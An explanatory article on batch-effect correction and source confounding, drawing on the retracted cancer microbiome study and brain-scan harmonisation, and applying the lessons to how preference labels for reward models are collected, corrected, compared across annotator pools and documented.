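In 2020 a study in *Nature* reported that cancers could be identified by the microbes in them. It used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequencing data, and found a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of its classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. The researchers had trained them on data normalised with Voom-SNM, a procedure meant to remove batch effects.

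Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found that the normalised values identified cancer types even where the original data contained no microbes. One of the most important features for recognising an adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus. None of the 79 samples of this cancer contained it, but after normalisation 71 of them had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could recognise the cancer from that number alone.

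The team then selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero, so the original counts gave a classifier nothing to learn from. When they replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original study's code, the classifiers detected a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. All of that accuracy must have come from the normalisation. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step had gone wrong.

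The original researchers defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They said the normalisation had never used cancer type as an input. They also compared original and normalised data within each of seven sequencing centres, and found that classifiers performed equally well on both and relied on similar microbes. Another correction method gave similar results, and accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the labels.

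These checks do not explain how samples without any reads came to share a value. One possible explanation is that the normalisation used something correlated with cancer type, such as the sequencing centre, and so marked the cancer types without being given them. Such a mark would be the same for every cancer within a centre, so comparisons within centres could not reveal it. The shuffled labels are weak evidence too, because the team appears to have shuffled them after normalisation. That breaks any link between the marks and the cancer types, so accuracy would fall whether or not the marks were there.

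The study's microbial counts also had an error unrelated to batch correction. They included many fragments of human DNA, because some published bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, recounted the microbes in 4,550 of the samples and found that half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. Sepich-Poore and colleagues replied that only about 1% of the genomes in their database were contaminated. But Ge and colleagues point out that a single common human sequence in a bacterial genome can produce tens of thousands of false matches. The error also weakens the defence of the normalisation, because that defence used the original counts as its standard of comparison.

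*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. The notice doesn't identify which error was decisive, and Gihawi and colleagues consider either one sufficient. More than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them in *Retraction Note* (2025) after they reanalysed their data and could not reproduce their results.

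A correction can also reveal the answer when an analyst supplies that answer as an input. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) predicted people's ages from brain scans made at several sites in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. To preserve differences due to age, ComBat needs the age of every person whose scan it corrects, including people in the test set. The table gives the average error in years.

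| Correction | Each site has a separate age range | All sites have the same age range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| ComBat, with the test subjects' true ages | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| ComBat, without ages | 15.9 | 6.0 |

When site and age coincided, the version of the correction that used the true ages looked best, but it could not be used to predict an age that was unknown. When site and age were unrelated, correction made little difference.

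Something similar could happen if a developer used ComBat on the numerical features of responses and told it to preserve the difference between winners and losers. ComBat rescales the distance between a reading and the average expected for its group. Suppose winners average 1 on some feature, losers average 0, and the correction for one vendor halves these distances. A response with a reading of 0.5 then becomes

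- 1 + (0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75 if it won
- 0 + (0.5 − 0) / 2 = 0.25 if it lost.

After the correction, two responses that had been identical on this feature would differ according to the label. A reward model trained on the corrected data would do very well on a random split, but its accuracy would fall on a new source without labels, where the developer could not apply the same correction.

Cleaning the labels could have the same effect. In the example with 700 labels from pool A and 300 from pool B, a developer might estimate each pool's taste from the whole dataset and delete as noise every label that contradicts it. This would remove 23% of pool A's labels and 40% of pool B's. On a random split, a model that recognises the pools would then rise from 72% to 100% accuracy. But the model would learn that the longer answer always wins on prompts like pool A's. On a new source with similar prompts,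 it could score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

### Over-correction

Surrogate variable analysis can treat biological variation that the analyst didn't specify as a batch effect. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, using stem cells that researchers had treated to develop into different tissues. They set the method to preserve only the treatment effect.

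The correction worked well by the usual standards. Samples no longer clustered by processing date, and genes known to respond to the treatment stood out more clearly. But the correction also removed the difference between male and female cells. One gene on the Y chromosome was over 256 times as active in male cell lines before the correction, but showed no difference afterwards. The same happened to a gene whose activity depends on how many copies of it a person has inherited. Both differences survived when the team specified them in the model. The correction also hid that some cell lines had responded unusually to the treatment, which would matter to anyone studying those lines.

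Jaffe and colleagues conclude that researchers with a new question have to go back to the original data and correct it again. A developer who publishes only a corrected preference dataset would create the same difficulty for anyone who wants to study a difference that the correction removed.

The brain scans show how much over-correction can harm prediction. When ComBat was not given people's ages, it removed so much information that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Nieto and colleagues also predicted sex from scans at two sites, one with 95% women and the other with 5%. Correction without the true sex reduced the model's chance of correctly ranking a randomly chosen woman and man from 97% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Identifying the site may have helped the uncorrected model, but probably not much, since it still reached 92% in a separate test where every site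 had equal numbers of men and women.

Over-correction could erase a minority's preferences. Suppose pool A supplies 90% of the labels and prefers longer answers, while pool B supplies 10% and prefers shorter ones, and both preferences are real. A reward model that can distinguish the pools' prompts can favour longer answers for A and shorter ones for B. If the developer treats pool B's preference as a source effect and removes it, the model will favour longer answers everywhere.

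| Accuracy | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 77% | 77% |
| Pool B | 60% | 40% |
| All labels | 75% | 73% |

The overall figure falls by only two percentage points, which a developer might accept in order to remove a bias. But for people who share pool B's taste, the model would now be wrong more often than right.

A method that searches for unrecorded sources would be especially prone to mistaking valid judgments for bias and removing them. Annotators who all disagree with the reward model's predictions in the same way might have attended the same bad training session, but they might also all be nurses who noticed something the other annotators missed.

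Penalties that make a reward model's features independent of the source could also remove information the model needs. Suppose again that one vendor labels only coding questions and another only medical ones, and that the preferred length depends on the subject and not on the vendor. Features that carry no information about the vendor would then carry none about the subject. If the penalty succeeded completely and the vendors supplied equal numbers of labels, the model would learn the same length reward, +0.34, for both subjects. Its accuracy would stay at 77% on coding questions but drop from 60% to 40% on medical ones, although there was no source effect to remove. It could also lose other knowledge that depends on the subject, such as when an answer needs a warning about side effects.

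A classifier trained to identify the vendor from the corrected features would then do no better than chance. A developer who used only that test would conclude that the correction had worked, just as the stem cell correction seemed to have worked when the processing dates disappeared.

### Safeguards

To avoid leaking answers, a developer should estimate the correction from training data only. In cross-validation, analysts divide a dataset into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each fold. Each time, they should re-estimate the source terms, the amount of shrinkage and any rule for deleting labels without using the test fold. Answers can still leak when the folds are kept separate. In the age experiment, Nieto and colleagues fitted the second version of ComBat to training data alone, but it still required the true ages to correct the test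 scans. So a developer should also check that the correction can be applied to a pair whose label is unknown. The source-adjusted Bradley–Terry model meets this condition because it scores new responses without source terms.

A test with shuffled labels can reveal leaks that the developer has overlooked. The developer picks the winner of each pair at random, then repeats the whole procedure, including the correction. The reward model now has nothing to learn, so its accuracy on 2,000 independent test pairs should be between about 48% and 52% in 95% of runs. An accuracy of 60% would mean that the procedure had leaked label information to the model. The developer has to shuffle the labels before the correction, or the test will miss the kind of marks that Gihawi and colleagues found. The random-number simulations by Zindler and colleagues work on the same principle, and they can also reveal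 false confidence if the developer counts how many source or subject differences appear significant.

Shuffled labels cannot reveal over-correction because they contain no real preferences that the correction could remove. To test for it, a developer could change some of a small pool's labels so that its annotators appear to prefer answers with examples, then check whether that preference survives the correction. The stem cell study followed the same logic, since the known difference between the sexes showed what the method had removed.

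Finally, developers should report results with and without the correction. Nygaard and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for genomics, between data corrected with and without protecting the group differences, to show how much the findings depend on that choice. A report on a reward model should give accuracy for each source separately, including the smallest, and for at least one source that the developer left out of both training and correction. If the correction raises accuracy on a random split but lowers it on the left-out source, the developer should suspect a leak. If it lowers accuracy mainly for one pool, the developer should find out what that pool's annotators wanted before discarding their preferences.

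## Collecting data so that sources can be compared

The corrections above work badly when each source covers different subjects. A developer who has not yet bought the labels can prevent this with three techniques that laboratories use: randomising samples across batches, sorting similar samples into blocks, and running the same reference material in every batch. Using these techniques to buy preference labels is mostly a proposal, though two datasets already apply parts of it.

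### Randomising and blocking

*Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* traces good design to replication, randomisation and blocking, three principles that the statistician R. A. Fisher formalised in 1935. Randomisation means assigning samples to batches by chance. Blocking here means grouping similar samples, then spreading each group evenly over the batches.

*Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* describes an experiment in which four laboratories received the same 16 RNA samples, from male and female mice of four strains. One laboratory processed them twice, so the paper counts five centres.

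| Centre | Order of work | Genes differing between strains | Genes differing between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised | 285 | 6,360 |
| 2 | Females washed while males waited in the cold | 376 | 18,910 |
| 3 | Females washed while males waited in the cold | 426 | 17,475 |
| 4 | Strains split over two days | 6,362 | 8,872 |
| 5 | Strains split over three days | 5,361 | Over 8,000 |

Centres that processed the strains separately found far more differences between strains, and those that processed the sexes separately found the most differences between sexes. The centres also differed in other ways, but a comparison within centre 4 also suggests that separate processing was the cause. At one threshold, that centre found 313 and 458 differences between strains it had processed on the same day, and 820 to 1,206 between strains it had processed on different days.

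Randomisation did not fully balance the sexes across batches at centre 1. The centre ran one batch of 12 samples and one of four, and three of the four happened to be male. With eight males and eight females, a random draw of four is at least that uneven 57% of the time.

*Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* (Mulvey and Lundby, 2026) advises against relying on chance to allocate samples, because randomising balances batches on average over many repetitions, but a laboratory runs its experiment once. The paper's program starts with a random allocation and swaps samples between batches to improve the balance. For 200 heart biopsies, it reached a balance score of 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.512 for the researchers' own allocation. The program is designed to maximise this score, so the comparison doesn't show that the study's estimates improved. It also balances only recorded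 properties, whereas randomising balances unrecorded ones too, on average. *OSAT*, an earlier program, combines the two approaches by randomising within blocks and then improving the result.

A developer buying labels could sort the prompts by domain, language and the pair of models that wrote the responses, then split each group at random between the pools so that every pool labels part of every domain. Sorting first matters most for small groups, which chance alone can divide unevenly. If a coin flip assigned each of 20 Polish prompts to one of two pools, one pool would get at least 14 of them about 12% of the time. The developer should also spread each group over the delivery weeks. Otherwise, a vendor that sends all the coding labels first and all the medical ones last will confound subject with collection wave.

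### Reference materials and shared items

Researchers can't randomise samples across batches if each batch has to contain a different group. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, recommend running a reference sample in every batch and dividing each reading by the reference's reading for the same gene. If a batch effect doubles all the readings for a gene, it doubles the reference's reading too, so the ratio stays the same.

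They tested this on cell lines from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters, with one twin as the reference. In the confounded version, each batch contained samples from only one of the other three people. ComBat could not separate batch from person, but the ratios could. Adding three reference samples to a batch of 96 raises the cost by about 3.2%. The test conditions were favourable because all the samples were the same type of cell. The method cannot correct a gene that is inactive in the reference.

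The counterpart in preference data is a fixed set of shared items that every pool judges. In the example where pool A labels only coding questions and pool B only medical ones, the log-odds that the longer answer wins are 1.6 lower for the medical labels. How much of that difference comes from the pools and how much from the subjects cannot be determined from these labels alone. If pool B's log-odds are 1.0 lower than pool A's on shared items, the pools account for 1.0 of the difference and the subjects for the remaining 0.6.

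This calculation assumes that the pools differ by the same amount on shared items as on their own work. *COBRA*, a correction method for single-cell data, assumes the opposite, and found in tests that the average difference between batches varied significantly from one cell type to another. Since annotators' tastes may also vary by subject, shared items should resemble the pools' ordinary work as closely as possible.

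Repeating the shared items each week can also reveal drift within a pool. If 200 items go out every week to different annotators, and two annotators from the pool choose differently on 30% of pairs, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 11 percentage points between two weeks. Comparing the first three weeks of a six-week contract with the last three would lower the detectable change to about 6 points.

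The reference items have to stay hidden among the ordinary work, or the vendor might take more care over them. Their correct answers also have to stay the same. A question about who the South African president is would stop being a good reference when the president changes, so the developer should replace a few items at a time and keep the rest for continuity.

### How many labels a comparison needs

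Suppose a trusted panel has supplied a reference label for each pair. Pool A agrees with the panel 70% of the time and pool B 65%. If the pools judge different random pairs, the number of labels each needs is

n = [1.96 · √(2 · p(1 − p)) + 0.842 · √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_A − p_B)²,

where p_A is 0.70, p_B is 0.65 and p is their average. The number 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The result is about 1,380 labels per pool. Large differences need far fewer. To tell pool A's 77% preference for longer answers from pool B's 40% takes fewer than 30 labels per pool.

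If both pools judge the same pairs, the number of shared items needed depends on D, the share of pairs on which the pools choose differently:

n = [1.96 · √D + 0.842 · √(D − (p_A − p_B)²)]² / (p_A − p_B)².

| Pairs on which the pools choose differently | Shared items needed | Labels from both pools together |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 30% | 940 | 1,880 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,260 |
| 10% | 310 | 620 |

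The first row shows the case where the two pools' mistakes are unrelated, so sharing items between them would save nothing. Usually both pools find the same pairs difficult, so they disagree less often than in the first row.

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that show roughly how often crowdworkers and experts disagree. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a relevant graduate degree judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their labels differed on 23.6% if ties count as a third answer.

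A disagreement rate of 9.2% is too low for planning, because pairs that produce unanimous labels are easier than most. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed on 23% to 27% of pairs even within one pool. For single labels from two pools, 30% is a more cautious guess, and a pilot would give a better one. At 30%, sharing items cuts the number of labels needed by about a third.

This reduction in the number of labels needed disappears if the labels are not independent. If each annotator judges 50 pairs and results from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.02, the number needed almost doubles, rising by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. It is therefore better to have many annotators each judge a few shared items than to have a few annotators judge many.

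In Jha's data, the pools disagreed about as often when the two models in a pair were far apart in quality as when they were close, so a random selection of items should work as well as a set of hard cases. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, which often left their pool without a majority. Collecting three labels per pair from each pool would usually produce a majority.

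Averages can completely hide the disagreement between pools. MultiPref's responses came from six models, and both pools' labels ranked those models in the same order. A developer who compared only the rankings would have concluded that the pools were interchangeable. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the pool would have altered the ranking 86% of the time.

### Reversing the strong and weak models

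For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues built pairs in which the usually stronger model wrote the worse answer. They first had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off topic. The stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 then answered the rewritten prompt, producing a well-written answer that did not suit the original. The older DeepSeek-V3 wrote the good answer. Telling a strong model to make subtle mistakes did not work.

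The team wanted pairs that would be hard to tell apart, but the design also addresses source confounding. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 700 of 1,000 ordinary pairs. A reward model can then be right 70% of the time by favouring the strong model's style. If the developer adds 400 reversed pairs, in which the weak model wins, each model has 700 wins and style alone no longer predicts the winner. If the developer instead adds 1,000 reversed pairs, the strong model wins only 35% of the time, and the reward model could learn to penalise its style.

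Nemotron-Cascade's mixture lacks the ordinary half of this design for its two versions of DeepSeek-V3. The responses in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 predate both versions, so a reward model that could distinguish them could learn that the newer one always loses. The reversed pairs might still weaken a general link between polished writing and winning. The reward model's ablations vary its starting model but not its data, so they do not measure this effect.

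A complete design would include good and bad answers from both models. It would also need several kinds of bad answer, because off-topic answers mainly teach a reward model to check relevance.

### Changing one thing at a time

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models. Existing datasets were unsuitable because those with ratings and those with comparisons also differed in their prompts, responses and annotators. So the team had the same annotators rate two responses to each prompt and then choose between them.

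With the data matched in this way, the format mattered little. On RewardBench, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on comparisons scored 91.5. A version that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so each score is uncertain by about half a point, which is more than the gap between 93.0 and 92.7.

Comparing unmatched datasets could have been badly misleading. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, earlier models trained on HH-RLHF's comparisons scored no more than 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2's ratings scored above 80%. Anyone comparing only those two datasets might have attributed a 20-point gain to the ratings.

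Even in the matched design, the annotators always rated the responses before comparing them, so the ratings may have influenced the choices. Reversing the order for a random half of the tasks would show whether they did. A developer could compare vendors the same way, by keeping the prompts, responses, instructions and interface fixed and changing only the annotators.

### What to record

Later researchers can't benefit from a good design if the dataset doesn't show who judged what. The following records would let them run the tests for source confounding.

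| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Anonymous annotator number, pool, vendor and qualifications | Comparing pools and allowing for repeated labels from one person |
| Date, instruction version and interface version | Separating drift from a change in the task |
| Prompt collection, with a user or conversation number | Keeping related prompts together when splitting data |
| Model and version behind each response, and the prompt it received | Testing for response origin |
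| Order of the responses on screen | Detecting a habit of choosing one side |
| Every label, including ties, skips and discarded labels | Repeating the analysis with other filtering rules |
| How the pair reached its pool | Telling random assignment from selection by subject |

Discarded labels matter because filtering can remove disagreement between pools. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped contested pairs and ties. If a shared item had three labels from pool A and two from pool B, the same rule would tend to keep only pool A's labels when the pools disagreed. To compare pools, a developer should filter within each pool or not at all.

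Public datasets keep very different amounts of this information.

| Dataset | Labels released | Information about who judged | Items judged by two pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four per pair | Individual annotator, expert or crowdworker | All 10,461 pairs |
| MT-Bench human judgements | Individual votes | Benchmark author or recruited expert | 292 groups of votes |
| PRISM | One person's scores per conversation | Detailed user information | None |
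| HelpSteer2 ratings | Averages only | None | None |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Up to three per pair, with reasons | Vendor, deducible from the subset | None |

NVIDIA's description of HelpSteer3 lists the domain, language, conversation, responses and preferences for each pair, but not annotator IDs or the names of the models that wrote the responses. The team used 17 models and more than 6,400 annotators, so adding these two fields would make many more tests possible with little extra work.

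MultiPref comes closest to providing the data needed to compare annotator pools, but its two pools differ in expertise and worked on the same project. It therefore cannot show how annotators from two vendors differ when they have the same qualifications.

### When only specialists can judge

Annotators need expertise in the subject they judge, but each subject doesn't need its own vendor. Fully crossing annotators with subjects may be impossible, because a travel writer can't judge a proof and most software engineers can't judge Korean prose. HelpSteer3-Preference reasonably required degrees, programming experience or fluency. Two vendors could still each recruit qualified engineers and split the coding prompts at random, which would separate vendor from subject without asking anyone to judge unfamiliar material.

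This may be hard to arrange. Lambert writes that vendors prioritize large or well-known customers and that buyers have to book coding and mathematics annotators weeks ahead. A small contract costs about $500,000, and splitting it between two vendors would mean two rounds of calibration. The developer could instead give the second vendor a small share of each subject. This design still produces estimates, though they are less precise, as the earlier calculations for partial overlap showed.

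If each subject has only one qualified pool of annotators, all the pools can still judge everyday prompts. Engineers, clinicians and translators could label the same few hundred general questions alongside their own work. This resembles the design of Song and colleagues, in which two shared cell types link each batch to the next. In their example, blood samples from different patients all contain T cells and B cells, even if only some contain cancer cells.

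For preference labels, the developer already knows the type of each prompt, so one type labelled by both pools would be enough to estimate a constant difference between them. A second shared type would test whether the difference is constant. If clinicians' log-odds for the longer answer are 0.8 below engineers' on travel questions and 0.7 below on cookery, the developer can reasonably expect a similar gap in medicine. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.1, the developer has no good basis for predicting the gap in medicine.

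Non-specialists can also judge responses to some specialist prompts, with their labels used only for measurement and not for training. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts judged the same pairs. A difference between the two groups' labels would reflect both expertise and the groups' other habits, so it would not isolate the effect of either, but it would show how much the choice of group matters.

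When a dataset has no overlap at all, the developer should publish the number of pairs for every combination of source and subject, including the zeros, and report accuracy for each source. The developer should describe any difference as a joint effect of source and subject, and can add a range for the effect of the subject based on stated assumptions. In the example with coding and medicine, the joint difference is −1.6. If pool B's log-odds could plausibly be up to 0.5 below or above pool A's on the same questions, the effect of the subject lies between −1.1 and −2.1. People would then want shorter answers in medicine than in coding under every assumption in that range.
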